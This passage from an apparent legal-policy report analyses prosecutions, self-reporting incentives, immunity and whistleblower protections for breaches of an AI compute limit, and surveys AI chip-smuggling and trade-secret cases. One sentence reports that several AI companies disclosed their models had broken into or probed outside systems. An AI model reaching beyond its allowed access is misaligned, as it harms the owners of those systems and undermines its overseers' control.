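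Another condition is that the company had "no preexisting obligation to disclose the misconduct" to the department (McCullough 2026). If Congress required AI companies to report every overrun to prosecutors, those reports would not count as voluntary, and the companies could at best hope for Part II. Congress could avoid this by requiring companies to report to the regulator instead and treating a copy sent promptly to prosecutors as voluntary.

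### Whether the company would gain by reporting

A declination would spare the company a conviction and a fine, though the company would have to give up its profits from the violation. An exporter's profits are fairly easy to calculate, but an unreleased model may not have earned anything. The company could lose very little and keep an illegal model that it expects to be worth $1 billion. Prosecutors could insist that it delete the model as part of fixing the problem, but a compute statute should require deletion explicitly so that a company can't gain by breaking the limit on purpose and then reporting itself.

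The policy can also give a company too little reason to report when a declination is uncertain. Suppose the minimum fine is $100 million and the company sees a 50 percent chance that the government will discover the illegal training run anyway. If it stays silent and cooperates only once caught, it can hope for a $50 million fine, so its expected cost is $25 million. Reporting is cheaper if it leads to a declination. But if prosecutors decide the run is too serious for one, the company will probably pay between $25 million and $50 million under Part II, which is no better than the expected cost of silence. It might still report to reduce the risk of a conviction. An 80 percent chance of discovery would raise the expected cost of silence to $40 million and make reporting more attractive.

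WilmerHale also cautions that companies may not want to give up a good-faith defense in return for a Part II settlement. The AI company might have such a defense, because the run was legal if its chips ran 10 percent slower than assumed.

The people deciding whether to report may also have more to lose than the company does. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* explains that the policy applies only to companies. A chief executive who ordered the run would therefore be reporting a crime that could send them to prison, in order to save shareholders a fine. The exchange works best when someone uninvolved can decide to report, such as an independent board or a new owner. A company controlled by its founder may have no such person.

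### Fewer prosecutions

If prosecutors have been using these policies to charge more people, the number of cases should show it. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research project that obtains case records from the department, counts federal white-collar prosecutions in each fiscal year, which ends in September:

| Fiscal year | White-collar prosecutions | Policy on individuals |
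|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10,162 | Before the Yates memo |
| 2015 | About 6,900 | Yates memo, from September |
| 2021 | About 4,800 | The 2018 relaxation |
| 2024 | 4,332 | Monaco memos |
| 2025 | 3,862 | Criminal Division memo, from May |
| 2026 | A little over 4,000 | Department-wide policy, from March |

The figures for 2011, 2024 and 2025 come from TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025). The 2025 figure is a projection from half a year, and the 2015 figure is a projection from that summer. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) gives the 2026 estimate, based on 2,008 cases in the first half of the year. It puts the estimate a sixth below the level of five years ago, which implies about 4,800 in 2021. The 2026 estimate may prove too high, because prosecutions in the six months to June were 18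 percent lower than a year earlier, according to TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026).

The decline began before the Yates memo and continued under presidents of both parties, so the policies on individuals probably did not cause it. Neither the strict policies nor the relaxed ones reversed it.

These totals are a crude measure of how often prosecutors charge executives. About 99 percent of the cases are against individuals, but many involve tax fraud, identity theft or false medical claims rather than decisions made inside large companies. Narrower counts are mixed. Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime* (2026) found 51 prosecuted financial fraud cases in 2025, the fewest in a decade and 30 percent below the ten-year average of 73. But the department's Fraud Section, which handles many complex corporate cases, charged more than 250 people that year (Mondaq, *DOJ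 Highlights 2025 Fraud Enforcement Activity*), roughly as many as in 2024 (*2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year in Review*, 2026). In antitrust, the number of people charged fell from 66 in 2015 to 20 in 2024. None of these figures rose as one would expect if prosecutors had made individuals a higher priority in practice.

### Whether companies sacrifice junior staff

Critics say a company can use the exchange to blame middle managers, while its leaders keep their jobs and the company escapes conviction. Garrett's study of settlements from 2001 to 2014 supports much of this, since prosecutors charged nobody at two-thirds of the companies and mostly middle managers at the rest.

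Boeing's settlement over the 737 MAX is a later example, and a useful comparison for AI because the case involved software and a deceived regulator. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had misled the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Prosecutors charged one individual, Mark Forkner, the plane's former chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

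*Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump*, a newsletter article by The Intellectualist (2026), reports that Alibaba and its American payment processor agreed in June 2026 to pay $600 million over illegal drugs and pill presses sold on Alibaba's websites. Both companies received non-prosecution agreements. By late July no related case against an individual was publicly known, though prosecutors may still bring one.

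Other cases show that a company's cooperation can lead to charges against its leaders. In July 2026 prosecutors declined to charge Campus Eye, which manages an eye-care practice, and indicted its founder, according to Sidley's *DOJ Grants First Healthcare Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had declined to charge a private equity firm that had bought the company Unicat and then reported Unicat's illegal sales to Iran and Venezuela. Unicat's former chief executive, whom the firm had no reason to protect, pleaded guilty.

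The person responsible may also really be a junior employee. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how the National Security Division declined in 2025 to prosecute a NASA contractor that had reported an employee's export violations. The employee, a program administrator named Jonathan Soong, had secretly sold flight software to a Chinese university and was sentenced to 20 months in prison. Convicting him was fair, and it was probably also fair not to prosecute the employer he had deceived. The criticism is more serious when a company benefits from a crime that its leaders encouraged.

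### The department's reply

The Department of Justice answers that rewarding companies for reporting allows it to "quickly pursue culpable individuals". This argument is persuasive when a company reports a crime that nobody else knew about, because without the promise of leniency prosecutors might have had no case against anyone. Even one conviction of a middle manager is then a gain. The argument is weaker when prosecutors already know about the crime and the company only helps them investigate.

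Declinations also probably free few prosecutors. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counts only five corporate declinations in 2025, and only 44 of the 4,332 white-collar prosecutions in 2024 were against companies. Corporate cases take far more work than most, but dropping a few of them could not make up for the department's loss of a quarter of its lawyers, reported in *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* (Wiggins, 2026). More than half of the prosecutions it brought in 2025 were about immigration. Matt Graves, a former US attorney quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Matt Graves Discusses White Collar Enforcement Trends with Financial Times* (2026), said that having fewer prosecutors leads to fewer cases.

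Prosecutors have also been charging a smaller share of the white-collar suspects that investigators refer to them. TRAC found that they filed charges in 24 percent of these referrals in the first half of fiscal year 2025, compared with 30 to 50 percent in earlier years. In the first six months of President Trump's second term, the Justice Department dropped 23,000 criminal investigations, including white-collar cases, as it shifted toward immigration (Morales and Armstrong, 2026, *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*).

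Companies have also benefited from decisions other than declinations. Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* reports that the administration has canceled inherited enforcement actions against 205 corporations. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power, and a canceled action does not prove that the company was guilty. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* cites observers who say that Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, has repeatedly intervened in pending criminal cases against companies. An AI company with political influence might therefore hope to avoid prosecution without identifying anyone.

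A compute statute could make the exchange harder to abuse. If an officer had to certify a training run, that officer would be on record, and the company could not credibly blame an engineer alone. Congress could also bar prosecutors from finalizing a declination until they had either charged the senior people who approved the run or explained in writing to a judge why they had not. The 2015 Yates memo required similar explanations, but only from one official to another within the department.

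## Keeping staff willing to report when reports can lead to prison

Regulators learn about many AI incidents from the companies that caused them, and the companies depend on their staff to report problems. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In a letter to Senate leaders that month, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do.

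The threat of prison could weaken reporting, because people who fear prosecution may stay silent or write less down. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal model of AI companies' incentives, treats the pressure a reporting rule puts on a company as the penalty multiplied by the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form. If doubling the penalty cut that chance from 60 percent to 20 percent, the pressure would fall by a third.

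### Pilots and air traffic controllers

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

The US aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting system. It soon handed the system to NASA, because pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

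In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers immunity if they reported an incident within 72 hours, and made it an offense not to report one. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it. The immunity probably helped, but the new duty to report could explain much of the increase.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, prosecutors charged three controllers over a near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, and controllers reportedly filed half as many incident reports the following year. This is a single case in a small profession, but it is among the few in which anyone counted reports before and after a prosecution.

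People who defend such prosecutions reply that victims deserve a public trial and that no profession should decide for itself which mistakes are crimes. The "just culture" principle in European aviation law is meant to satisfy both sides by protecting honest mistakes but not gross negligence or willful violations. Aviation is therefore a good model for reporting an accidental overrun of a compute limit, but it is much less useful for deciding how to treat an engineer who knowingly launched an illegal run.

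### Nurses and doctors

Hospital staff often tell researchers that they fear punishment for reporting errors, but fear is not the only obstacle. In 2012 US government inspectors estimated that hospital staff had reported only 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not considered another 62 percent reportable. The remaining quarter were events of a kind they usually reported but had not this time. A clear definition of a reportable event might therefore help more than immunity, and such a definition is easy to write for a compute limit. For example, the law could require a report whenever an unlicensed run passes 80 percent of the limit.

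The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, shows why staff may still be afraid to report mistakes. In 2017 she gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. She admitted the mistake immediately. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal charges over medical errors, except for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct.

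### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was the first corporate official the US government criminally charged over the handling of a hack, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024). In *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction for concealing the breach.

The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to it about the company's data security. In 2016 hackers got in by a similar method and downloaded the names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked the hackers down, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan then approved new statements telling the commission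 that Uber encrypted its data, although the breach had shown that some was not. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

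Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the commission anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether that mattered, because Uber had such a duty and the jury must have found that he willfully caused the company to break it. An AI executive who stops a company from filing a required incident report could be guilty in the same way. An engineer who merely says nothing is less likely to be guilty of misprision, which generally requires an act of concealment.

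The conviction should encourage security chiefs to report breaches, because Sullivan would probably have faced no charges if he had reported the one at his company. But it also made them more aware that they could go to prison. In a 2024 survey by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds of security chiefs said they worried about personal liability. The survey did not measure whether they reported fewer breaches.

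### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds updates that about 18,000 customers installed. The case was civil, so Brown did not face prison.

The SEC's complaint relied heavily on internal presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues had described security weaknesses. A security chief could conclude that putting such warnings in writing is dangerous, even though a company needs them to fix its problems.

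A judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in July 2024 but let a narrow fraud claim over the company's security disclosures go ahead, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes that decision as an exercise of its discretion, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the case therefore set no rule about personal liability. Brown still spent two years as a defendant, which may frighten other security chiefs almost as much as a penalty would.

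### When lawyers run the investigation

Companies that discover a breach increasingly call a lawyer before they call a security firm (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine*). If a lawyer directs the investigation, the company has a better chance of keeping the findings confidential. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews to argue that this practice can leave companies and the public less secure.

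A court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report on the theft of 100 million people's data. Lawyers responded by further limiting written reports and recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes law-firm advice to "consider having no [investigative] reports prepared at all".

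These companies mostly worried about civil lawsuits. Executives who feared prison would have even more reason to avoid written findings. The mandatory logs and running totals described earlier would limit the resulting loss of information, because hiring a lawyer after an overrun does not make ordinary business records confidential.

### Immunity and its price

Immunity is the most direct remedy. There is some precedent in computer security, where researchers who look for flaws may break hacking laws. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them, as *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) notes.

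Full immunity means prosecutors cannot charge the person for the reported crime. Under the narrower "use immunity", they cannot use the person's statements, or evidence the statements led them to, but can still prosecute using other evidence. Such cases are hard to win. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, because his televised testimony to Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial. For a junior engineer, full immunity is simpler, and prosecutors give up little by granting it.

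Immunity for staff who report crimes they took part in lets guilty people go unpunished, and jurors may distrust a witness who escaped prison by accusing someone else. Immunity for the people in charge would also defeat the purpose of the law. In 2024 the Justice Department's Criminal Division began offering non-prosecution agreements to people who disclosed certain corporate crimes in which they had taken part. It excluded chief executives, chief financial officers and anyone who had organized or led the scheme.

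A legislature can also punish concealment more severely than the violation. The model offense already does this for reckless overruns, which carry up to 3 years in prison, compared with 10 for lying about them. But the heavier penalty can discourage someone who has already lied from admitting it. An officer who signs one false certificate and regrets it a week later could face 10 years for coming forward. The law should therefore give people a short time, perhaps 14 days, to correct a false statement without punishment, provided the regulator has not already discovered it.

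### Paying whistleblowers

The Justice Department began a three-year whistleblower awards program in August 2024. It can pay up to 30 percent of the first $100 million that the government confiscates from a company, if the government confiscates more than $1 million. The program does not cover breaking a compute limit, and it excludes people who took a meaningful part in the crime. It would also work badly for violations involving an unreleased model, which may have no profits to confiscate.

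Under American tax law, the government can reward someone for reporting a scheme and still punish him for taking part in it. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told American authorities how it helped rich clients evade taxes. He was not open about his dealings with his largest client, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In 2012 the tax authority paid him $104 million. The payment probably encouraged other bankers to come forward, but they would also have known about his prison sentence.

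Awards that grow with the penalty also give employees a reason to delay reporting, because their share of the fine will be larger if the violation grows. For violations of a compute limit, an award that starts at a fixed amount and shrinks the longer the employee waits would be better.

### What the AI whistleblower laws cover

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would bar employers from retaliating against employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. A worker who wins a case would get their job back and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

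The bill has not become law. Smulison reports in *The Future of AI Regulation* that the Senate and House versions are both pending, and they will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the amendment gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote.

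Under California's SB 53, which is already in force, any employee can report a violation of the law, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law (LawAI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. The risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

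SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. Employees can also sue for damages, which is probably the more serious threat. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws. This might remove some of these protections.

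A compute limit would make both laws more useful, because an employee could report a clear violation without having to predict a catastrophe. Transparency International U.S. (2025) argues in a coalition letter that the federal bill can fulfill its potential only if there are meaningful AI laws to enforce.

Neither law gives anyone immunity from prosecution or pays an award. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the company could claim that it dismissed an engineer for launching an illegal run rather than for reporting it. The bill borrows its burden of proof from aviation law, so once the engineer showed that the report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. That would be hard to prove if the company had kept the manager who ordered the run.

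### The engineer who followed orders

Suppose a research head orders an engineer to launch a 40-day run on 1,000 chips. Both know that the company has no license and that the run will pass the limit of 10^24 operations on day 29. The model offense does not directly cover an engineer who launches a run on orders, but prosecutors could charge the engineer with aiding and abetting.

Suppose an engineer who stays silent has a 5 percent chance of two years in prison and would pay $2 million to avoid each year. The expected cost of silence is then $200,000. Reporting without immunity might raise the chance of prison to 50 percent and the expected cost to $2 million. The engineer might also lose stock. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. If the engineer lost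 a similar amount by reporting, the total expected cost would be about $4 million.

Immunity would cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, which is still $1.8 million more than the cost of staying silent. Some engineers would report anyway because they thought it was right. To persuade the others, the law would have to protect their stock or pay an award of about $2 million.

| When the engineer reports | What the regulator can still do | Prosecution for the run | Award |
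|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Stop the run before it breaks the limit | Full immunity | $2 million |
| Day 30 | Stop the run a day after it breaks the limit and secure the model | Full immunity, if the regulator did not already know | $1 million |
| After investigators make contact | Use the engineer as a witness | No automatic immunity; prosecutors can offer leniency | None |
| Never | Rely on logs and other witnesses | Up to 10 years as an accomplice | None |

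An engineer who reports on day 30 should still get immunity, because the report comes before the model is finished on day 40, after which the company may copy or release it. Without immunity, an engineer who hesitated for 29 days would have no safe way to come forward. The award should be smaller for a late report, so that engineers still have a reason to report early. The company should pay the award on top of its fine.

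The immunity should be automatic, because few engineers would report a violation if a prosecutor could still choose to charge them. It should not cover the research head, who gave the order and could have cancelled it, though a judge could reduce the sentence for a prompt confession. It should cover an engineer who falsified a log on the research head's instructions, provided the engineer admits this in the report and identifies the false entries.

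This gives a legislature a reason not to exempt engineers from accomplice liability altogether, as the earlier discussion of the model offense suggested. An exempt engineer need not fear prosecution as an accomplice, whether they report or stay silent. Conditional immunity is harsher on an engineer too frightened to report, so it would be fair only if the law also protected the engineer's job and the regulator kept the engineer's name secret for as long as possible. In a criminal trial, the defendant would usually have the right to confront the engineer as a witness.

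## Prosecutions for AI chip smuggling and AI trade-secret theft

Prosecutors who have charged individuals over AI have mostly accused them of smuggling chips to China or copying an employer's trade secrets. No one has yet stood trial for exceeding a compute limit, because no American or European law sets one. The defendants in smuggling and trade-secret cases are usually brokers, owners of small companies or engineers acting alone. The best-known defendant, a Google engineer, faced up to ten years on each of seven counts and received just under one year in total. Smuggling has continued, though the figures are too rough to show whether the prosecutions reduced it.

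### Operation Gatekeeper

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The resulting shortage made smuggling very profitable. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the gray market in chips, said "the money is just too good" (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide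 what the goods were and where they were going. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. He agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court scheduled his sentencing for February 18, 2026, though judges often postpone sentencing a cooperating defendant until he has testified against others.

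Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through straw purchasers, people who pose as the real buyer. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After officials detained a shipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released.

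Yuan and Gong both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to 10, mainly because prosecutors charged Yuan under export control law and Gong under smuggling law.

On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, the same chip model Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The policy change gives defendants no legal defense, because they had no license when they shipped the chips. But it may make future smugglers less likely to see the offense as wrong.

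### Front companies and group chats

Prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen in November 2025. Ho and Li allegedly set up a fake real-estate company in Tampa to buy Nvidia chips and ship them to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Raymond, who ran an electronics business in Alabama, allegedly supplied the chips. Gerut reports that 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a shipment of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and another of 50 H200 chips. The maximum sentence is 20 years for each export violation and each money-laundering count, and 10 years for each smuggling count (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025).

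In a case from March 2026, prosecutors put messages between alleged smugglers in court records. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly organized their purchases in a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most often used for AI). In 2024 Kelly drafted a pitch to recruit partners for selling chips to China. Within half an hour, Zheng replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" because it might draw the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

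The group's big orders failed. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but the seller's compliance checks stopped the deal. An order for another 500 servers also fell through. Prosecutors accuse the three men of conspiring to smuggle chips and evade export controls, and a conspiracy does not have to succeed to be a crime.

In January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy over the export of AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*).

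Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over chip smuggling. They have also detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

### The Supermicro case

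Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of the large California server maker Supermicro, is the most senior person charged so far. He was also a business development executive and board member there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in March against Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun for allegedly conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China through a pass-through company in Southeast Asia. Gerut puts the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion, more than 15 times the value of the chips in Hsu's case. Prosecutors also say the conspirators set out dummy servers to convince inspectors that the real ones had not moved.

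Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October. The court has reportedly moved the trial to March 2027. If Sun testifies, he may be able to say what Liaw knew about the servers' destination. But a guilty plea does not always include a promise to cooperate, and a defense lawyer would tell the jury that Sun had a reason to blame someone more important.

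Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which began an internal investigation. Under *respondeat superior*, prosecutors could have argued that the alleged crime benefited the company because it involved selling billions of dollars' worth of Supermicro servers.

### What larger companies paid

In two recent cases at larger companies, the government imposed financial penalties on the company instead. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty. Its employees had transferred restricted design technology to a Chinese university that the US government links to simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence paid $95 million to the Commerce Department, and further fines and forfeitures brought its net total to about $140 million. Prosecutors did not announce charges against the employees when they announced the plea.

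Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, accepted a $252 million civil penalty in February 2026 for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most that export law allows for sales of this size, and less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue of roughly $28 billion.

If a company makes a profit of $63 million, or half the price, on sales like these, a $252 million penalty deters it only if it believes there is more than a 25 percent chance of being caught and paying in full. The legal cap limited the penalty here, since Applied Materials could easily have paid more.

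If prosecutors had treated Hsu the way they treated Cadence, Hao Global might have paid a fine and Hsu might not have been charged. He was probably easier to charge because he owned the company and was directly involved in the exports. At Cadence, prosecutors would have had to work out which employees and managers knew the transfers were illegal.

### Linwei Ding and the intent to benefit China

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centers. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The documents covered Google's own AI chips and the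 software that lets thousands of chips work together to train a model.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese company. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

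Prosecutors first indicted the former Google worker in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one of each for seven categories of secrets. His lawyers argued that he had copied the material to remember his own work. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that a jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after deliberating for about three hours.

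To convict Ding of trade-secret theft, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to use the secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google. To convict him of economic espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that his crime would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled, rather than only a private Chinese company.

In a June order that let those convictions stand, Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding uploaded the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

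On August 20, Chhabria set aside the seven espionage convictions, partly because the theft that prosecutors had described to the jury ended in April 2023, while their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese government bodies dated from September 2023 onward. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to do so as early as May 2022 and that the December download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria was not persuaded, and pointed out that they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

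The judge also thought the later evidence was weak. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he planned to hand secrets to an official. At most, the judge wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

That last point is debatable. A company that sells a government a copy of Google's computing platform surely benefits that government, whatever the seller's motive, and the statute covers people who know of the benefit as well as those who intend it. The argument about timing is stronger, because a person must have the guilty state of mind when committing the crime. Ding's clumsiness also helped him, because it made a long-standing plan to help a foreign state harder to believe. The judge called the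 theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The same problem could arise under a compute limit. Suppose a research head gives a presentation two months after an illegal training run ended and correctly states the total compute used. The slide would prove that they knew the total by then, but not that they knew it in time to stop the run. To prove that, prosecutors would need a warning or a certificate from before training ended.

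A drafter could also learn from the espionage counts and leave out any requirement that the defendant meant to endanger the public or help a foreign power. Such requirements make an offense sound more serious, but prosecutors must then prove the defendant's ultimate purpose as well as the act.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today gives $25,000, presumably because one of them made a typing error. The larger figure is a tenth of the maximum fine for a single count.

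The odd length of the sentence may have to do with immigration law, which treats a theft offense as an aggravated felony and a ground for deportation if the sentence is at least one year. Ding is a Chinese national. He is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

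### Other engineers

Several other engineers have faced criminal charges over chip technology since the start of 2025. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. In February 2026, prosecutors in Northern California charged three engineers with taking processor secrets from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran.

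Prosecutors and courts in Asia have been harsher. In February 2025 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to a Chinese competitor. That August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets from TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and asked for sentences of up to 14 years. Both countries depend heavily on their chip industries, which may explain the severity.

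### Who faces charges

The table summarizes the main American cases. The timing column measures time from the start of the conduct. Where the defendant has not been convicted, that conduct is only alleged.

| Defendants | Charges | Conduct and value | Latest known outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Smuggling and unlawful exports | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips | Pleaded guilty; sentencing set for February 2026 | 12 months to guilty plea |
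| Fanyue Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle | Relabeling Nvidia chips for export | Pleaded not guilty | Arrested December 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan | Conspiracy to break export controls | Arranging inspections and false explanations | Pleaded not guilty | About 25 months to arrest |
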